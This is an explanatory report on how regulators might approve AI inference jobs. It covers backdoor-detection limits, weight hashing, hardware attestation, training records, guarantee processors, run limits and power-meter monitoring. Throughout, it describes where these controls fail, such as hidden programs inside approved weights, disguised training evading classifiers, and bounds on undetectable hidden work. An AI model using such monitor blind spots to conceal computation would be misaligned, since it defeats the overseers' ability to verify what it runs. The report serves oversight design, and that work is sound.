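Cryptographic results show that, under standard assumptions, no efficient test can find some kinds of planted behaviour (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024, *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*). This limit applies to networks deliberately made to resist detection.

The question is open for networks trained in the ordinary way. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce cryptographic concealment, though a trained network could still be very hard to read. They also suggest that access to the whole training process, including the data, may be enough to detect behaviour hidden in the finished weights.

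Planted behaviour is provably easy to detect in some simpler programs, such as decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. Christiano and colleagues prove that if the behaviour is triggered by one randomly chosen input, a defender can usually recognise that input by counting the questions the tree asks before answering. They know of few other defences that examine how a program reaches its answer, and nobody has shown whether an efficient defence of this kind exists for trained transformers.

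## Writing the terms of an approval

A reviewer can attach conditions to an approval even without being able to prove that a hidden program is absent or reliably find one that is present. The conditions can specify which files run, limit how much each run may do, and require measurements during the run.

### Naming the files

A weight hash prevents a customer from passing every test with one file and then running another, so whatever the reviewer learned by testing the file also applies to the run. But the hash does not exclude anything already in the file, such as a hidden program.

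The hospital's approval has to include hashes of the inference code and its settings, the software that splits text into tokens, the system prompt, and any adapter or starting grid that the code loads. The reviewer can put these hashes in a list and hash the list, which gives one fingerprint for the whole job. This burdens honest customers, because converting the weights from 16 to 8 bits or fixing a bug in the code changes the fingerprint. A hospital that fine-tuned its model every week would need a new approval each time.

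The reviewer should also keep a copy of the weight file, since nobody can recover a 15-gigabyte file from its 64-character hash. If a better inspection tool appears later, the reviewer can run it on files already approved.

A hash on a form records only what the customer intends to run. With attestation, the hardware provides signed evidence of what it actually loaded. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a version that uses secret keys in protected hardware. The hardware uses these keys to sign a record of the software the machine loads at startup, along with a temporary key for signing any code or data it loads later. An auditor with the full logs can check the signatures and confirm what ran.

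In April 2025, Nvidia's attestation technology covered only a single server, and Nvidia did not claim that it resisted sophisticated physical tampering. Petrie and Aarne therefore thought this kind of attestation might be enough for domestic regulation but not for agreements between hostile states. Attestation also doesn't stop the owner from running other software without a record. To prevent that, the gate would have to refuse any job whose attestation doesn't match an approval.

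Attestation would settle which of the reviewer's two otherwise identical requests had run, but not what its weights compute.

### Records of how the weights were trained

Christiano and colleagues suggested that access to the whole training process might reveal behaviour that inspecting the finished weights would miss. An approval could therefore require a training record. Yonadav Shavit made an early proposal for such records in 2023. As Petrie and Aarne describe the method, the system takes snapshots of a chip's memory at random times and stores their hashes securely. The developer later gives an auditor the full snapshots, with the code and data that explain how training got from each one to the next. The auditor can check the snapshots against the hashes and repeat some of the training.

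A training record with snapshots of the weights would be strong evidence against most of the additions to Qwen and Granite. Ordinary training does not widen a model between two snapshots and fill the new space with zeros and a working arithmetic circuit. The weights in the last snapshot must match the file in the request, or someone could edit the file after the record ends.

A small edit is much harder to catch. Ordinary training changes nearly every weight between snapshots, so a few thousand edited weights would not stand out. The auditor would have to repeat the stretch of training in which the edit was made. If the record has 1,000 stretches and the auditor repeats 50 at random, the chance of including that one is 5%.

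Repeating the entire training run takes as much computation as the original. With 20 training tokens per weight, the hospital's 7.5-billion-weight model would take about 6.8 × 10²¹ operations, or 250 days on one A100 at peak speed. A regulator with 100 GPUs could manage that, but some models of this size train on about a hundred times as much text. Different machines also round differently, so the auditor has to accept small mismatches.

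The record should cover the training data too. Petrie and Aarne suggest hashing data as it enters the system and comparing the hashes with those of data an auditor has inspected. Small amounts could enter without an explanation, provided the hardware logs the total.

A complete record would still show only where the weights came from. The MicroPy experiment suggests that a network can learn to run programs through ordinary training, which would leave nothing irregular in the record. However, the record would list the training data, and a dataset full of program runs is far easier to recognise than an interpreter in the weights.

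### Hardware that checks a declared workload

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building checks of this kind into AI hardware. A small open-source chip called the guarantee processor would sit next to each AI chip and monitor its work. A secure enclosure around both would detect tampering and respond by erasing secret keys and, optionally, disabling the AI chip. In the paper's "interlock" design, all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through a point that the guarantee processor can read and control.

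The guarantee processor could issue signed receipts for work. For example, three devices might each certify how many operations they contributed to a result, and a final receipt could state only that the total was below a limit. If the receipts add up to everything a data centre's chips could have done, they also show that no unreported run took place. The receipts do not reveal the customer's data or methods.

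Petrie and Aarne consider several ways to check what kind of work a chip does. An auditor could read detailed logs, or software could scan for patterns typical of banned work. Customers could also be limited to a programming interface that doesn't offer banned operations. Under the strictest option, the customer would declare every operation, and the guarantee processor would check that the chip performs exactly those.

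A declaration made in advance suits the hospital, which could declare up to 1,000 passes per letter, each through the same 32 blocks. This approach works for a fixed number of steps of a dense network, which uses all its weights on every token. A mixture-of-experts model chooses different weights for different tokens, so its operations can't be declared in advance, but the customer could declare them as they happen.

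To test the declaration, the guarantee processor would recompute randomly chosen parts of the results. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving it about 1/192 of the computing power of an Nvidia Blackwell chip. If it rechecked that share of the work and an undeclared change affected 1,000 checkable pieces, it would have a 99.5% chance of catching at least one.

A check like this would exclude a second model running as a separate job, changes to the weights during a run, and software that feeds internal values back in as new input, because each requires operations that are not in the declaration. A program inside the declared weights would pass, because it uses only declared operations. For example, if the file held networks A and B side by side, the guarantee processor would find every multiplication correct.

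Petrie and colleagues also describe licences that expire and a list of permanently allowed workloads. Authorities would sign a particular model, with particular safeguards, as safe to run. Petrie and colleagues warn that permanent approval is risky because people may discover a model's dangers long after its release. An expiry date seems the better choice for a weight file that nobody can fully read.

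The hardware can detect little of what happens outside the enclosure. It can't determine who benefits from a run, or whether a network is a complete system or part of a larger one. Nobody has built all of this yet. Petrie and Aarne estimated that hardware integrated into new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier AI development, starting when a manufacturer begins work. Replacing the network cards of existing machines could be faster. In November, Kimpson, Baker and Graham noted in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) that tamper-resistant ways to read a chip's own counters did not yet exist.

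### Limits on tokens, inputs and stored state

Ordinary inference software can already enforce most limits on a run, and a reviewer can find those limits in the code. The table shows the maximum that the hospital's limits allow, counting 17 bits per token and two operations per weight.

| Limit | Entry in the request | What it allows at most |
|---|---|---|
| Generated tokens | 1,000 per letter | 32,000 blocks in sequence; 2 kilobytes of output |
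| Input tokens | 8,000 per letter | 17 kilobytes of input |
| Both together | 9,000 per letter | 1.35 × 10¹⁴ operations |
| Letters | 20,000 a day | 2.7 × 10¹⁸ operations; 42.5 megabytes of output |

The cap on generated tokens limits how many steps can run in sequence. At 32 blocks per token, 1,000 tokens allow a chain of 32,000 blocks, and a longer input doesn't lengthen the chain. An AES circuit that needs eight tokens to pass on each result could run a chain of 125 encryptions per letter.

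The total number of operations depends mostly on the input, which accounts for eight-ninths of the tokens. Lowering the cap to 400 generated tokens (about 300 English words) would shorten the longest chain by 60% but reduce the total by only 7%. The reviewer therefore needs both limits, and can base them on what a summary requires without estimating which hidden programs might exist.

The amount of work a model can do in parallel depends on the total number of token positions it processes. If every position tested one encryption key, the hospital's limits would allow 180 million tests a day. Trying every 40-bit key would take about 17 years, and trying every 128-bit key would take more than 10²⁷ years. Even if each position tested a few keys, the limits would rule out the 128-bit search, and they do so even if the reviewer does not know what is in the file.

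The day's work is about a tenth of what one A100 could do in a day at peak speed. Real inference runs well below that speed, but a hospital with ten GPUs for this job would still have a lot of unused GPU time. A token cap applies only to the approved job, so the approval should also limit GPU hours.

The ban on carrying anything over keeps the longest chain at 32,000 blocks. If work could continue from one letter to the next, the chain could reach 640 million blocks a day. The ban has to cover the inference software's cache as well as notes. The software stores the keys and values of earlier tokens there to avoid recalculating them. For the hospital's network, the cache holds about 4.2 million bits per token, roughly 250,000 times as much as the token itself can carry.

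The approval can allow a service to save the cache for its system prompt, since the named code, weights and prompt already determine what that cache contains. Many services do this because the prompt is the same every time, and banning all caching would raise costs for no good reason. The software should clear everything else after each letter, including the state of any recurrent layers and any weights that change during a run.

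The Turing-machine constructions show that a cap on context length does little by itself to limit computation. An approval that uses such a cap therefore also has to limit the number of generated tokens and exclude external memory. It has to exclude tools as well, because a tool call can start work that the token count doesn't include.

Limits on input matter most if the weights contain an interpreter. The approval can allow only plain text, not embedding vectors, and require each letter to carry a digital signature from the hospital's records system. Petrie and colleagues similarly suggest an authenticated connection between a human user and the network. A signature would exclude text from outsiders, but not unusual text that staff type into a letter. Filtering by content is more awkward. A rule against long strings of numbers would exclude some programs, but also laboratory results.

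Output limits help keep large results inside the machine. At 42.5 megabytes a day, sending out a copy of the 15-gigabyte weight file would take almost a year.

### Reduced precision as a safeguard

A reviewer can disable some hidden programs by rounding the weights. Suppose a matrix contains both 1 and 289, and an 8-bit format covers the range from 0 to 289 in 127 equal steps. Each step is about 2.3, so the 1 rounds to 0. A circuit that needs both numbers would stop working, but a language model usually tolerates small changes to its weights.

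Other constructions are much harder to break by reducing numerical precision. Even very coarse number formats can exactly represent the −1, 0 and 1 that Brösamle and Eckstein's networks use. A customer can also store a circuit at higher precision than the language model around it, as in one version of Sah's models.

Rounding the weights is therefore an easy extra precaution, but not a reason to approve a file. If the reviewer requires it, the customer has to round the weights before the tests and the hashing, because rounding produces a different file. Some users would lose accuracy, and rounding might disable exact arithmetic that someone had added for a good reason.

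Specifying the number format has a more dependable benefit for measurement. Kimpson and colleagues found that the energy per operation on an A100 varied about 25-fold across all the formats they tested, but only twofold within 16-bit floating point. An inspector who knows the format can therefore infer much more from a power meter.

### Measuring a run from outside

Studies from 2026 show that inspectors can often recognise training from a GPU's physical behaviour. This helps them check compliance with an inference approval, which excludes training.

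Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine standard counters from Nvidia chips, including power, temperature and memory use. They read these once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. Their classifier detected 98.9% of the training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others, for an overall accuracy of 98.2%. When operators disguised training in ways absent from the classifier's examples, detection averaged above 90% but fell to 43% in the hardest case. The method depends on the chip reporting its counters accurately.

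An inspector's own sensor avoids that dependence. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They recorded five seconds at a time while the GPU ran 17 language models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. Training was recognisable mainly by a dip in power during the weight update at the end of each step. The classifier caught at least 99% of training under three of four disguises and 48–88% under the fourth. Adding a test for the dip raised detection under the fourth to at least 98%.

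Both classifiers learned from examples of training. The method in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) suits an approval better because it needs only recordings of the approved work. A monitor learns the GPU's current patterns as it reads prompts, generates tokens or sits idle, and flags anything else. On one H200, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. It also detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

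Almost all of those hours were idle time, and fewer than 30 minutes were token generation. The monitor raised no alarm in those minutes, but such a short test can't rule out a true rate of six false alarms an hour. A simpler version of the monitor, trained on recordings from a single day, flagged 29% of honest token generation on other days. Inspectors have to witness the recording, because a monitor that learns from unapproved work may later fail to flag it. They should also test the monitor regularly with known training runs.

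A meter for a whole building is easier to install than one for each GPU. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to detect large training runs, in which many GPUs alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results. The method tracks this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down, and the meter needs to take only two readings a second. With five minutes of data and false alarms allowed in 1% of cases, the method detected at least 96% of runs that nobody tried to hide. When runs were hidden with the most effective technique tested, it still detected at least 87% over a full day. But all the data was simulated, and other machinery with a similar rhythm can trigger the alarm. The method would not help with the hospital's job, which fits on one GPU.

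| Study | Signal | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Chip counters, nine GPU models | 98.9% of training runs | 3.06% of other runs |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Supply current, one H200 | 97% of recordings correctly classified | Included in the 97% |
| Kimpson | Supply current, one H200 | 188 of 188 hidden episodes | One in 8.8 hours |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data-centre power | At least 96% of unconcealed runs | 1% of five-minute windows |

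### How much work a power meter can miss

Detecting training is easier than measuring how much work took place. The A100 study, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, derives an upper bound on the hidden work that a meter can't exclude. As a fraction of everything the chip could do in the declared format, the bound is

$$\beta = \min\left[\,h\,\frac{r_{\text{high}} - r_{\text{low}}}{r_{\text{c}}} + \frac{\Delta P}{r_{\text{c}}\,F},\;\; 2(1-h)\right]$$

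Here *h* is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses. The energy per declared operation lies between $r_{\text{low}}$ and $r_{\text{high}}$, and $r_{\text{c}}$ is the least energy that a hidden operation could take. The uncertainty in background power is Δ*P*, and the chip's peak speed is *F*. The first part of the formula covers energy that the inspector can't account for. The second part covers time that the declared work leaves free, and it is doubled because hidden work could use a faster number format.

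In measurements of 16-bit declared work on an A100, each declared operation used 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules and each hidden one used 0.51, with an uncertainty of 41.2 watts. The A100's peak speed is 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The hospital uses about a tenth of one A100, so the bound on hidden work is 0.1 × 1.09/0.51 + 0.26, or about 0.47 of peak speed. This means the meter can't exclude hidden work of almost five times the declared amount.

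The bound is 1.16 in the worst case over all values of *h*. Kimpson and colleagues also measured real pairs of runs that drew the same energy even though one run in each pair did extra work, up to 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The true limit is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

The meter is much more useful when inspectors have more information. The worst case falls to 0.34 if they repeat the declared work on their own hardware and measure its energy. It falls to 0.059 if they can also assume that hidden work resembles one of two transformer blocks from the study and that the chip is never in its coldest idle state. Both figures require knowing the chip's clock speed, which no deployable method can yet verify. Under the strictest assumptions, the hospital's bound would be about 0.04, or 40% of its declared work.

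### Telling one weight file from another

None of these studies tested whether a sensor can distinguish two weight files with the same architecture. Gargiulo and Kulp trained their classifier to put all 17 models into the same classes, so it had to ignore differences between models. Rahman and Tajdari ran DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, whose full versions share an architecture, but labelled both as inference. Kimpson used a single model with 168 million parameters throughout.

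The closest attempt is sept-usc's *Wave*, which monitors models through detailed hardware counters. Rahman and Tajdari report that it identifies families of inference workloads with 87–93% accuracy. However, collecting the counters makes a job take 13 to 54 times as long, and a family of workloads is much broader than a particular weight file.

One result suggests that a model's weights might measurably affect its power use. When Kimpson and colleagues changed only the numbers in a matrix multiplication, the energy per operation varied about 1.9-fold, partly because zeros take less energy. Running a file padded with billions of zeros, like Sah's Granite model, might therefore draw noticeably less power than running an ordinary file of the same shape. Two trained files with similar spreads of values would probably draw similar power. Both predictions would be easy to test.

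An inspector can check which file ran more directly by repeating a sample of the work. If the software records each letter, its summary and the seed for its random choices, the inspector can run the approved file on the same letter and compare the summaries. Checking 1% of the hospital's letters would take about a minute and a half a day on an A100 at peak speed.

If someone used different weights for 20 of the 20,000 letters each day, and each of those summaries changed as a result, the inspector would have an 18% chance of catching at least one on the first day and a 99.8% chance within 30 days. Rounding occasionally changes a word, so the inspector should use the same type of hardware and investigate mismatches before treating them as violations. Patient privacy is a greater obstacle. The hospital could run the comparison on its own attested machine so that the letters never leave the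 building. The comparison would catch a substituted file, but not a second network within the approved file that leaves the summaries unchanged.

### Three approval policies

The reviewer can combine these terms into a looser or stricter policy.

| | Any network of a given architecture | Listed weight files | Listed files with limits on inputs and state |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer examines | Code and settings | Code, settings and each file | The same, plus inputs, outputs and stored state |
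| What the policy excludes | Larger networks; training routines and tools missing from the code | Also edited or substituted weights | Also long chains of work and inputs from unapproved sources |
| What could still run | Any program that fits in the weights | Any program in a listed file or in a prompt that the file can interpret | Programs short enough to fit within the limits |
| Cost to legitimate users | Very low; they can fine-tune freely | A new approval for every update, conversion or adapter | The same, plus limits on long documents, tools and memory |

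Approving an architecture gives the reviewer very little control over what runs, so it makes sense mainly where the amount of computing is too small to matter. Petrie and colleagues propose a rule of this sort, under which small clusters with limited outside connections could run anything.

Approving listed files takes more work, but one review can serve all the customers who use the same public model, and there may be thousands of them. Petrie and colleagues suggest that authorities could sign the most popular models, so that most chips used for inference would never need a general licence. The policy is hardest on customers who fine-tune their own models, even if the changes are harmless. A reviewer could approve their models faster if they supply a training record that starts from a listed file.

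The hospital would lose almost nothing under the strictest policy, because its letters and summaries have a natural maximum length and the job needs no tools. But a company that sells a coding assistant would lose most of its product, since its customers pay for long contexts, tools and memory. The company could accept listed files, but the reviewer would then have to rely more on measurement and on repeating samples of the work.

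A research laboratory that saves a new checkpoint every hour could not work under either of the stricter policies. Its approval would have to limit total computing and require training records, and the reviewer would have to accept not knowing what each checkpoint computes.
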